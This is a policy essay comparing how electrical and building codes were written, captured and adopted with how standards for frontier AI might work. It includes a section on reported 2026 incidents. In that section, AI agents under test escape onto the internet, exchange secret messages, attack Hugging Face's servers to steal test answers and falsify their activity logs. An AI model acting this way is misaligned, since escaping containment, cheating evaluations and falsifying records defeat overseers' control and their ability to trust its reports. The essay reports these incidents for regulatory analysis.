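Pool lights, solar roofs and batteries each had a written rule two to four years after the first good evidence of a hazard, which is roughly one revision cycle. Hoverboards took a few months. In the other rows, most of the decades of delay came after the hazard was known, either because nobody had yet invented a fix or because the committees were slow to extend one. A faster revision cycle would not have sped up the invention of the arc-fault interrupter, but it might have led the code to require interrupters in laundries sooner.

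### What the committees had to go on

ESFI's *The Electrical Safety Cycle* describes the usual sequence. Agencies and laboratories identify a problem from statistics and research. Someone develops a technology to deal with it, and an independent laboratory tests the technology. A code committee considers requiring it only after that testing.

Much of the raw material consists of short accounts of single accidents. The files of Florida's building commission include U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission records on pool shocks. In one case, two people felt a tingling after someone switched on the pool light. One got out, but the other tried to leave by a metal ladder, was thrown back into the water and died. In another case, in August 2012, a 15-year-old girl's limbs went numb at the deep end. Her father turned off the power and pulled her out. She had no pulse but, according to the record,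 was expected to recover fully.

Records like these are very useful to a committee because each gives a place, a piece of equipment and a probable cause. The girl's near miss is about as informative as the death. The accidents are also independent of each other, so a pattern across several of them is evidence of a common hazard. Fire departments file reports on the fires they attend. Insurers have claims from thousands of buildings and can see which equipment is costing them money, even when nobody has been hurt. An accident investigation like the one at McMicken examines a single case in much more detail.

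These records also show that a new rule can leave old hazards in place. In 1992, 24 years after the code began to require interrupters for pool lights, the chief electrical inspector of San Bernardino County wrote that faulty pool lighting had killed seven people in California, Texas and Louisiana in the previous several years. Anchales (1992), in *Swimmers Beware of Faulty Pool Lights*, blamed obsolete systems that corrode with age. The electrical code typically applies only to new buildings and major renovations, so an old pool can stay dangerous until its owner upgrades it.

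### Did the rules save lives?

Average annual electrocutions in the United States fell 77% between 1971–1980 and 2011–2023, and those from consumer products fell 92%, while household electricity use roughly doubled. According to ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*, an estimated 1,101 people a year were electrocuted in the first period, 491 of them by consumer products. In the second period, the averages were 249 and 41.

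ESFI estimates that consumer-product electrocutions would be 1,118% higher without ground-fault interrupters. The recent average is 41 deaths a year, so this would mean about 500, almost exactly the level of the 1970s. ESFI therefore seems to attribute the entire fall to interrupters, which overstates their effect.

One reason for doubt is that about half of American houses were built before interrupters existed, according to the commission's estimates in ESFI's *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters (GFCI)*, and as many as 43 million homes may have none. If old and new houses were otherwise equally dangerous, and interrupters worked perfectly but only in new houses, household deaths would have fallen by about half. They fell by much more. Some owners of older houses installed interrupters, and the code began to cover replacement sockets in 1984, but safer appliances must have helped too.

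Subtracting deaths involving consumer products from the total leaves 610 deaths a year in the 1970s and 208 recently, a fall of two thirds. Many of these people died at work or from touching power lines, where a bathroom interrupter could not have protected them. Other changes were also making electricity less deadly, such as better working practices, better equipment and perhaps better emergency medicine.

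The interrupter still seems to work, since the commission estimates that proper ground-fault protection could prevent 47% of the electrocutions that still happen. The code likely saved thousands of lives, but nobody can work out the number from the national totals.

The effect of wiring rules on fire deaths is even harder to isolate. Deaths in home fires have roughly halved since the late 1970s, but over the same period most households bought smoke alarms and many people gave up smoking. Both probably did more than any change to the wiring rules.

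### What AI incident reports have supplied so far

Frontier AI's closest equivalent to the pool records is the reporting system set up by SB 53, a 2025 California law. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text at Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also file reports. Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to the office's page for the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. In the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators called timely reporting essential for keeping the authorities informed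 of emerging risks.

The first serious incident came within months, and the law did not apply to it. In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages. About 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Some falsified parts of their activity logs.

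At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as physical injury and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, and the attack had happened during an evaluation. The breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards were not reportable either. An incident in May, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, was also not reportable, and the public learned about it only when Reuters reported it in September. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

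People had been using the products in the table, usually for years, before anyone wrote a rule, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A reporting duty copied from consumer safety, where the danger starts when someone sells the product, would not cover this sort of accident.

Even the reports that developers must file may be of little use to a code-writing committee. They are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state can share them with legislators, the governor and other agencies, possibly with redactions to protect trade secrets. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year. If the pool records had worked this way, a committee would have learned that several people in California had suffered electric shocks, but not about the light fitting, the ladder or the missing interrupter.

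Most of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI and investigators it invited. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. The groups agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards worked or how it responded. The utility at McMicken also chose its own investigators, but the battery supplier published a competing account and fire researchers wrote a separate report on the injuries, so readers could compare the accounts.

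Political pressure has begun to widen the duty. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face attack very well, but it might not cover an agent that takes over a website without touching confidential information, and it would not cover a model that helped someone make a weapon.

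Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules in September, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting November recommendations would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline standards, and let it order a dangerous model shut down. They followed "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their test environments, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Two days earlier, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) had reported that the state's attorney general was suing OpenAI. The lawsuit might reveal some of what the invited investigators agreed not to examine. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that address incident reporting, according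 to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Dozens of escapes with no reported deaths are, in a way, the kind of evidence that electrical committees have always worked from. But these escapes are less independent than they look, because a handful of companies build the models and the same outside tester made the same kind of mistake at both Anthropic and Meta. An attack by a thousand copies of one model on one company is evidence about only one model. In compensation, a developer can, within days, correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. That was not possible with the pool lights of San Bernardino County, and it is not possible with models that people have already downloaded.

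### Waiting for the accident

The most serious objection to copying the electrical code is that its committees could learn from deaths and still protect others afterward. Five people died in the accidents that Dalziel studied, and the rule that followed protected everyone who swam in a new pool. If the first clear evidence of an AI hazard is an engineered epidemic or the loss of control over a powerful system, there may be no chance to correct the standard in a later edition. An analysis for the California State Assembly quoted a warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm.

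Acting early also has risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because AI changes so fast that a premature rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. Arc-fault interrupters give this view some support, since a committee required them on engineering grounds and people were still arguing about their benefit many years later. But a few unnecessary breakers in every new house are a tolerable mistake, and waiting for a risk to be demonstrated makes sense only where the harm that demonstrates it is tolerable too.

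Tests and near misses can show that a hazard is real before it kills anyone. Laboratory work came before the rules for pool lights and solar roofs. With batteries, a committee was at work two years before the explosion, one company had admitted that its product could not stop the dangerous kind of failure, and a test method existed. Without that head start, NFPA 855 probably would not have come out in 2019.

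The battery case also shows that a warning has much less effect than an accident. It took an explosion for others to take the hazard as seriously as the people who already knew about it. 3M's statement did not make the owners of existing sites change anything, and nobody was responsible for telling the firefighters who opened the door in Arizona what it implied. Investigators still had to argue in 2020 that cascading failure belonged in the binding part of a standard.

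Something similar happened in California in 2024, when Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits of frontier developers and a means of shutting their models down. Eight members of Congress from the state had written to him that the dangers were "hypothetical". Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, now says it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is running for Congress, which gives him a reason to say so, and the bill was aimed at much larger disasters. But the audits would at least have given outsiders access to the companies before the summer of 2026. Since the attack, which the bill's critics had thought too speculative to plan for, Newsom has included parts of the bill in his own proposals.

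An AI code that relied on tests would therefore need to let a committee act on a test result alone and apply the resulting rule to models already in use. The electrical code lets committees act on test results alone but mostly avoids applying new rules to existing installations. An AI code would also need near misses relevant to each hazard. Developers have learned a good deal from the escapes of 2026 about sealing off test machines, but very little about whether a model could help someone build a pathogen. There may never be a harmless accident of that kind to learn from, which would leave a committee with only the tests.

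## Who captured the codes, and by what means

When a committee has only test results as evidence, its members must judge whether a result justifies a rule, and the companies that would pay for the rule often know the most about the tests. Companies in older industries had similar advantages. In the best-documented American cases, these companies mostly followed the written rules of the body they were influencing, so people inside it had difficulty stopping them.

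### Packing a vote

Conduit is tubing that carries electrical wires through a building's walls and floors. In 1980 nearly all of it was steel. A company called Carlon was starting to sell conduit made of PVC, a plastic, and said it was easier to bend and cheaper to install. Carlon asked the NFPA to approve PVC conduit in the 1981 edition of the electrical code. A code-making panel agreed, and the proposal went to the members' meeting.

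The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, then agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic conduit. The companies recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 on membership fees and attendance. Allied alone brought 155, including a sales director's wife and staff from two divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. None of the recruits spoke, and plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390.

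Only 2.5% of the association's members, who numbered about 31,500 at the time, decided the question. Without the recruits, plastic would have won by 390 to 164. The steel companies spent a little over $430 per recruit to reverse that majority.

Carlon appealed to the association's board, which answered that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Carlon also asked for an emergency amendment, which the association refused because the matter was not urgent enough. Allied's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that new members could vote after only 30 days. The association now requires 180 days. That rules out last-minute recruiting, but a company could still recruit voters half a year ahead.

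Carlon's parent company, Indian Head, sued Allied under the antitrust laws. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but had still subverted the process. It awarded $3.8 million, which the law automatically triples. The award covered only the sales Carlon lost because exclusion from the code put buyers off, not those it lost because states and cities had turned the code into law.

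Allied argued that companies may jointly lobby a government even when they want to hurt a competitor, and that influencing the electrical code was a form of lobbying because most states adopted it with little change. Seven of the nine justices disagreed. They held that a private association is not a legislature, and that a company that has an economic stake and exercises decision-making power in such an association has no antitrust immunity for the harm the standard itself does in the market. The steel companies remained free to lobby legislatures, or to argue their case to the association with scientific evidence. Justice White dissented, objecting that people who help write codes would now risk antitrust suits.

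There was also a real safety concern that PVC might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The 1984 code allowed plastic conduit only in buildings of less than three storeys, and the 1987 code allowed it in all buildings. Allied's lawyer argued that the delay had given the association time to take the danger seriously. Perhaps it had, but few of the recruits had the technical documents needed to follow the meeting, so if they made the right decision, it was by chance.

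### Controlling an interpretation

A company can also influence how a code is interpreted without changing its text. A boiler that runs short of water can explode, so the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to a set level. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a newer rival, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a cutoff that had a time delay.

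John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes these events in detail.

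An ASME employee routinely passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. Hardin treated the reply as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. The employee signed it on ASME's letterhead without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

The reply was wrong, because a cutoff with a delay is safe if it sits high enough for the delay to end before the water reaches the mark. When Hydrolevel complained in 1972, ASME's boiler committee conceded that the code did not forbid delays, but it added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. ASME investigated in 1974 after a newspaper article and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. James's part came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before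 the trial it had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The court held ASME liable for what its volunteers did with its apparent authority, even if they acted only to benefit their employers. It found that ASME had entrusted the interpretation to Hardin "without any meaningful safeguards". Justice Powell, dissenting with two others, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the organisation to crippling damages.

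An AI code would also attract many inquiries. If it required test machines to have no route to the public internet, developers would immediately ask whether a machine complies when it can download software from an internal server that is itself online. The answer could matter more than the original rule, and under ASME's old procedure a single volunteer could have given it without any public comment. A balance rule would not have caught the problem, because Hardin worked for an insurer and represented a different interest from James.

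### Reserving seats

The International Code Council, a nonprofit, publishes model codes for most parts of a building except the wiring, including an energy code that sets requirements for insulation, heating and lighting. In 2019 the New York Times reported that an undisclosed agreement gave the National Association of Home Builders four of the 11 voting seats on the committee for new houses. The report, summarised in Fine Homebuilding's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Home-Building Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes*, dated the first version of the agreement to 2002.

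"Undisclosed" is only partly right, because Wardell had told readers in the building trade, in *Code Builders*, that the two organisations had signed a formal agreement to keep the builders' share at one third. The council also published its committee members' names and affiliations. But people outside the trade had little reason to suspect that a contract guaranteed the builders' seats.

A committee of the House of Representatives asked the International Code Council to explain its agreement with the builders' association. The International Code Council (2021) replied that it had signed the agreement when most building codes were regional and it wanted builders to support a national one. The association nominates one third of the voting committee members, and the council's board, which consists of government officials, approves them. In 2011 the board extended the arrangement to the energy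 code. When asked whether it had studied how the make-up of its committees affected energy efficiency, the council said it had made no specific analysis.

Other groups besides builders had such deals. The pool and hot tub industry nominates a third of the committee for the swimming pool code, and the American Gas Association proposes half of the members of the fuel gas committee. Fire chiefs and state fire marshals also have guaranteed seats, so some of these agreements brought in people whose main interest was safety. The council said in its public reply to the Times, *The code development process is open, balanced and inclusive*, that industry representatives did not make up a majority of any committee. That may be true of the fuel gas committee too, but only narrowly, because the gas association proposes half of its members.

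The builders' seats may have slowed improvements to the energy code. DNV's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights*, a consultancy's blog post, reports that the 2009 and 2012 editions brought large gains in efficiency, while the 2015 and 2018 editions each brought about 1%. Considerable improvements were evidently still available, since the council itself cited an estimated gain of 8–14% for new homes under the 2021 edition. That counts against the explanation that the earlier editions had used up the cheap improvements.

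The builders could not have blocked the changes alone. They held four of the 11 votes, two short of a majority, and government officials had the final vote on every change. The 2021 edition became much stricter because city and state officials turned out in record numbers in late 2019 and voted for the efficiency proposals.

### Changing the procedure after losing

Less than 18 months later, on March 3, 2021, the council's board decided that the energy code would no longer go to a vote of government members. Architectural Record reported that thousands of officials had been eligible to vote, and that the board now gave most of the power to committees it appointed. Boyce (2021), in *ICC Eliminates Governmental Voting in Model Energy Code*, wrote that the council had received more than 200 written comments on the plan, over 75% of them opposed. Boyce, who worked for an organisation that campaigns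 for efficient buildings, described the supporters as mainly home builders and members of the fossil fuel industry.

The council's appeals board had suggested the change in September 2020, after hearing four appeals against the results of the 2019 vote. The board thought energy efficiency was highly technical and evolving, and would benefit from more time for debate and from continual updating. But structural engineering and fire protection are highly technical too, and the council kept the officials' vote for its other codes, as environmentalists pointed out to S&P Global. The timing also suggests that the losers of the 2019 vote influenced the change. NRDC's *Changes to Energy Code Process Strip Power from Local Voters* says the change disenfranchised hundreds of local governments that had opposed it.

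The new procedure follows ANSI's requirements, including the limits on dominance by one interest. On paper it is much closer to the electrical code's procedure than the old one was. But the change took the decision away from officials with no financial stake and gave it to a committee on which companies had votes, so adopting a balanced committee does not prove good intentions.

For the next edition, the new committees drafted requirements for wiring that would make it cheaper to install electric appliances and car chargers later. Staff advised them in a February 2022 memo that such provisions were within the code's scope, S&P Global reported. Gas companies, equipment makers and building owners appealed. The council's appeals board rejected the gas industry's challenges, but the board of directors overruled the appeals board in March 2024, according to Building Design + Construction's *ICC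 eliminates building electrification provisions from 2024 update*.

The International Code Council's board moved the contested provisions to appendices that states can ignore. The council explained that its directors thought the provisions concerned greenhouse gases, not energy conservation. The American Gas Association's *The ICC’s Board of Directors Made the Right Call* welcomed the decision as protecting the code's integrity. The efficiency group ACEEE (2024) objected that the council's written procedures gave the directors no authority to write the code, and that the directors had held no public hearings on the subject.

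It is fair to ask whether car chargers belong in an energy code, but the staff had answered that question two years earlier, and the committees had relied on the answer. A code for frontier models would also have a scope, and whoever interprets it could remove a whole hazard without any rule being voted down. OpenAI, for example, changed the scope of its safety framework by removing persuasion.

### Manufacturers who want the rule

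Steel companies and builders wanted to keep something out of a code, but a manufacturer can also gain by getting its own product into one. Even permission to use the product can be worth a great deal, since Carlon could not sell plastic conduit in most places without it. A requirement is worth more because builders then have to buy the product.

The arc-fault interrupter is the usual example of a captured code. A handful of companies make most American circuit breakers, and an arc-fault breaker costs several times as much as an ordinary one. When the code began to require the devices, these companies gained a guaranteed market. They also had people on the code's committees and knew more than anyone else about what the devices could detect. Some builders and electricians accuse them of using the code to make their own products a legal requirement.

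Even some of the evidence that looks independent has links to the industry. The electrical manufacturers' association, Underwriters Laboratories and the Consumer Product Safety Commission jointly created ESFI, the safety foundation that overstated the effect of ground-fault interrupters. Those links are a reason to check ESFI's other figures, though they don't mean the figures are wrong.

It is still hard to prove that manufacturers captured the arc-fault requirement. The commission's staff, who sold no breakers, wanted to extend it to more circuits. Manufacturers would profit from the requirement even if the breakers worked, so profit alone is weak evidence of capture. The loudest opponents were home builders, who save money when they install fewer breakers.

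An AI code would have the same difficulty. Companies that sell evaluations would gain from a rule requiring more evaluations. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day could limit the harm from an escaped or misused model, but it would also shut out every developer that lets people download its models. The companies most likely to propose that rule run their models on their own servers. As with the argument about toxic fumes from plastic conduit, the safety argument could be sound even if the people making it were trying to exclude a competitor.

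A committee can reduce the problem by specifying a result instead of a product. For example, it can require a developer to show that outsiders cannot extract dangerous instructions from a model, without naming a type of filter. This works only if somebody can test for the result.

### Are private standards weaker than public ones?

Cases that reached the courts or the New York Times are a poor guide to how often capture happens. Ross Cheit, a political scientist, tried a more systematic comparison in *Setting Safety Standards* (1990). He chose four subjects on which a government agency and a private body had both written safety standards: dust explosions in grain elevators, fires in aircraft, wood stoves and unvented gas heaters. For each, he traced how the two standards came about and compared what they required.

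Cheit did not find private standards consistently weaker than government ones, but he did find a clearer difference in how the two sectors worked. Private committees tended to act earlier and keep adjusting their standards, while agencies tended to step in after something had gone wrong, often with a single ambitious rule that they seldom revisited. This counts in favour of a revision cycle, since the advantage Cheit found in private standards was largely that committees kept revising them.

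Cheit studied just four pairs, though, and could choose only subjects on which both sectors had acted. In each pair, a federal agency had the power to write its own rule, which gave the private committee a reason not to be too lax. Frontier AI has no federal agency with that power, so Cheit's results may be too optimistic a guide.

### What the remedies would have prevented

Balance rules would have done little in the cases above. The steel companies won at a meeting of the whole membership, where no balance rule applied. The builders' one-third share equals ANSI's traditional limit for any one interest, and the energy code came under ANSI's rules only after the officials had lost their vote. A balance rule stops a single industry from filling a committee, which is probably why none of these companies tried to.

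Antitrust liability has more force. After Hydrolevel, a standards body could no longer avoid liability by not knowing what its volunteers were doing. In 2004, however, Congress weakened the threat. Standards bodies that register with the government no longer face triple damages, though the companies that take part in them still do. The lawsuits are also slow. Eight years passed between the vote on plastic conduit and the Supreme Court's decision, and 11 between Hardin's letter and the ruling against ASME, which came too late to save Hydrolevel's business.

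More importantly, antitrust law mainly protects competitors. Carlon and Hydrolevel could sue because they had lost sales. If all the makers of a product agree on a rule that is too weak, no competitor loses sales, and the people at risk would struggle to show an injury that antitrust law recognises. An open-weight developer shut out by an AI code might have a case, but someone worried that all the leading developers had agreed on a lax test probably would not.

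Even this protection is uncertain for AI. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the leading companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. In the September accord, the White House approves of their regular meetings to set standards, which Austin compares to a soft antitrust waiver. The next morning, the Federal Trade Commission revealed that it was investigating several of the signatories. Austin worries that the administration can tolerate the cooperation it likes and threaten the rest. A competitor could probably still sue, since a president's approval does not repeal the Sherman Act. But the companies would have less reason to fear the government if their standards were lenient than if the standards slowed development.

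Disclosure takes little effort, but it works only if somebody has the power to act on it. It would have helped Hydrolevel most. If ASME had published every interpretation with the names of the people who requested and wrote it, Hydrolevel could have challenged the reply within weeks. Disclosure helped less with the home builders. Their agreement became national news in 2019 and Congress obtained a copy, but the council still took away the officials' vote.

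Funded consumer seats address a different problem: ordinary people cannot afford to attend. A company can treat years of committee work as a business expense, while a consumer group has to raise the money. The European Union pays for organisations representing consumers, workers, environmentalists and small businesses to take part in European standard-setting. These organisations can see and argue about drafts, but they cannot vote on the final standard. Funding would help more if the seats carried votes and the money covered technical staff as well as travel.

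### Who sits on the AI committees

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members it counted came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society groups.

The group has a point of view, and it counted the people who take part in drafting, while national standards bodies cast the final votes. Still, companies and consultancies had roughly six people taking part for each one from civil society, and the people who draft a technical standard make most of the choices in it. Much of the committee's work also concerns ordinary high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, on which many outsiders have relevant expertise. A committee on frontier models might well have fewer outsiders.

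American arrangements for frontier models have even less outside participation. The leading companies drafted the September accord themselves, and three of them are planning a standards authority they would fund. Austin objects that no government regulator would back it and that the public has no part in the decisions. The article cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

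### Who should pay for the drafting

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose keeping company money out of the writing of the standards. They wrote in July, when the White House was considering a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute, NIST.

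They would separate three jobs and pay for them differently. Only neutral, non-industry money would fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

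Nguyen and colleagues mainly argue that a company that pays the people who define safety has influence over them even if it never asks for anything. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and public trust in the ratings later collapsed. They do not think a majority of public members on the board would solve this. FINRA's board has such a majority, but there are still concerns about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities.

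The cases from the older codes support part of this. Clean funding for ASME's office would not have stopped James and Hardin, because both were volunteers whose employers paid their salaries. The same is true of most people on code committees. To keep industry money out of the drafting, a funder would have to pay for the experts' time as well as the secretariat, which would cost far more than an ordinary standards budget. Nguyen and colleagues say "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the process, but they do not name a source for the money. Congress is the obvious source, and foundations are another, though some foundation donors made their fortunes from AI companies.

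Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, had been less worried about capture the year before. They admit that industry can capture private standards, but argue that careful institutional design and strategic government support can manage the problem. They also object to comparing private standards with an ideal regulator, because real governments are slow and the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's, whoever writes the rules. A government agency would also have to learn about frontier models from the companies that develop them.

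That last point is strong, and Cheit's comparison gives it some support. But the International Code Council had a design that Mueller and Yoo might approve of, with open proposals, public hearings and a final vote by officials without a financial stake. The design worked in 2019, and then the directors changed it. A good design would also need to protect itself from such changes, for instance with a rule that changes to the procedure need the consent of the voters who would lose power. A government could provide that protection by recognising the code in law only as long as the procedure stayed the same.

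### Can a committee be balanced when a few firms know the most?

Nguyen and colleagues observe that the scarcest resource will be people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way, and that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. On a committee of 21, developers could hold only a third of the seats and still win most technical arguments, because the other 14 members would depend on them for the facts.

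The electrical code has less of this problem. An electrician who has installed a thousand sockets and an insurer that has paid for fires they caused both know things about sockets that the manufacturer does not, and can contradict it from experience. Nobody outside an AI developer has comparable experience with a model that the developer uses only internally.

The gap varies by hazard, however. University biologists can judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen, perhaps better than the developer's own staff. Security researchers outside the leading companies can judge an attack, and companies such as Hugging Face have experienced one. For hazards like these, a committee could find qualified members who wouldn't benefit from a lenient rule, if developers were required to give them access to the models.

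It would be much harder for AI that automates AI research. The developers have the internal models, the records of how staff use them and most of the people who can interpret those records. Former employees could fill some seats, but many still own shares in their old companies. ANSI's practice of classifying consultants by who pays them would need to extend to shareholdings. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and make evaluation a separate career, with public scholarships and rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards working for a developer. Training these evaluators would take years.

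Rivalry between developers could help in the meantime. Anthropic's staff know enough to contradict OpenAI's about whether a test is feasible, and they have a commercial reason to do so if OpenAI's models would fail it. Steel and plastic manufacturers monitored each other in much the same way. But rivalry would not help with a rule that all the developers would find expensive, such as a long delay before using a new model for research, because they would all have the same reason to call it impractical.

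## How a private code becomes binding

Even if a committee resists capture, its code is only advice until governments, inspectors, electricity companies, insurers and courts give people a reason to obey it.

### From adoption to the electricity meter

First, a state or city adopts a particular edition. After that, "anything less is illegal", as Johnston (2026), in *Risky Business*, puts it.

Officials apply the code to individual buildings through the permit process. Texas adopted the 2026 edition effective September 1, 2026, and Houston reviews every permit application submitted since then against it, according to Houston Permitting Center's *2026 National Electrical Code Effective September 1, 2026*. An inspector then visits the site, usually once before the wiring is covered and again when the work is finished. If the inspector withholds approval, the electricity company will generally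 refuse to connect the building. The threat of refusal probably encourages compliance more than any fine, because few people will buy a house without power.

Insurance and lawsuits work later and less reliably. An insurer can charge more for a building with dangerous wiring, refuse to cover it, or dispute a claim after a fire. Someone injured by illegal wiring can sue, and courts in many states treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself.

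Following the code helps an electrician defend against a negligence suit, but the electrician can still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug operators did without them. A developer that met a lax AI code could also be held liable, unless a statute made compliance a defense.

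### How far the states lag behind

In early December 2026, the states were spread over five editions of the electrical code, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC Adoption List*.

| Edition | States |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10, including Washington from December 31 |
| 2023 | 18 |
| 2020 | 14 |
| 2017 | 1 (Tennessee) |
| 2008 | 1 (Indiana, which uses the 2017 edition for houses) |
| No statewide code | 6 |

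The 2023 edition became available for adoption on September 1, 2022, according to Citel's *Where Is the National Electrical Code in Effect as of 2025* (2025). The 18 states now using it took a median of 34 months to bring it into force. Ohio took 18 months. *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code* (Morris, 2026) reports that Wisconsin took four years and moved straight from the 2017 edition. These figures leave out the fastest states, which have already moved to the 2026 edition, but they also leave out 16 states that are still on an older one. Three years is a fair guess for a typical state. At least two more years pass between the last proposal and publication, so an idea for a new rule takes about five years to become law there.

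States can adopt a new edition faster if they want to. Minnesota's Department of Labor and Industry was reviewing the 2026 edition with a committee in September 2025, a month after its release, and the state brought it into force in August 2026. Massachusetts took only about eight months.

Connecticut recently joined what may be a trend towards longer building code cycles, mainly to keep housing affordable, according to Building Design+Construction's *Connecticut joins possible trend of longer building code cycles* (2026). The electrical manufacturers' association NEMA, whose members sell the equipment that new editions require, has campaigned since 2012 for states to adopt every new edition on the three-year cycle.

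### How the states removed home sprinklers

Adoption can also change what the code requires. In September 2008, members of the International Code Council voted 1,282 to 470 to require fire sprinklers in new houses, according to ProPublica's *Fire Fight*. The 2009 residential code applied the rule to new one- and two-family houses from January 1, 2011, as the council announced at the time.

The home builders had lost the vote by almost three to one, so they fought the sprinkler requirement in the states. By July 2019, 46 states had no statewide requirement for one- and two-family houses, though 20 of these let cities impose one, according to the builders' own association (NAHB, *Fire Sprinkler Mandates*, 2019). Two more states required sprinklers only in unusually tall or large houses. Only California and Maryland had kept the rule, and they were still the only two in July 2025, according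 to NFSA's *Maryland Leads by Example* (2025).

About half of the states that dropped the sprinkler rule did so by legislation, and most of the others dropped it when they adopted the code. CBS News reported that Texas lawmakers went further and banned cities from requiring sprinklers in new houses, by attaching the measure to a bill about licensing plumbers.

In South Carolina, the dispute over the sprinkler rule also blocked the rest of a building code update. The state's building codes council adopted the rule in February 2010. The builders' association spent more than $130,000 on lobbying that year, and the state House voted 89 to 19 to block the rule. The legislature eventually rejected the council's whole three-year update, so the state stayed on its 2006 codes until 2012, and local governments never used the new codebooks that the printers had already delivered. In 2012 the council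 voted for sprinklers again, six to three, late at night after some members had gone home. The fire marshal who had proposed the rule told ProPublica that he was pushed to resign the next morning, and the council soon reversed itself. By then an aide to the governor was checking possible appointees to the council with the builders' lobbyist.

The builders had a real argument about cost. Sprinklers add $4,000 to $5,000 to an average house, and builders put up roughly four million houses in the eight years or so after the vote, most of them without sprinklers. Equipping them all would have cost $16 billion to $20 billion. ProPublica looked for fires in houses built since 2009 in seven states that had blocked the rule, and found two deaths. Its records were incomplete, but the number is small. Colorado's builders argue in CAHB's *Fire Sprinklers in Single-Family Homes* (2026) that most fatal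 fires happen in older houses, which a rule for new houses would not cover.

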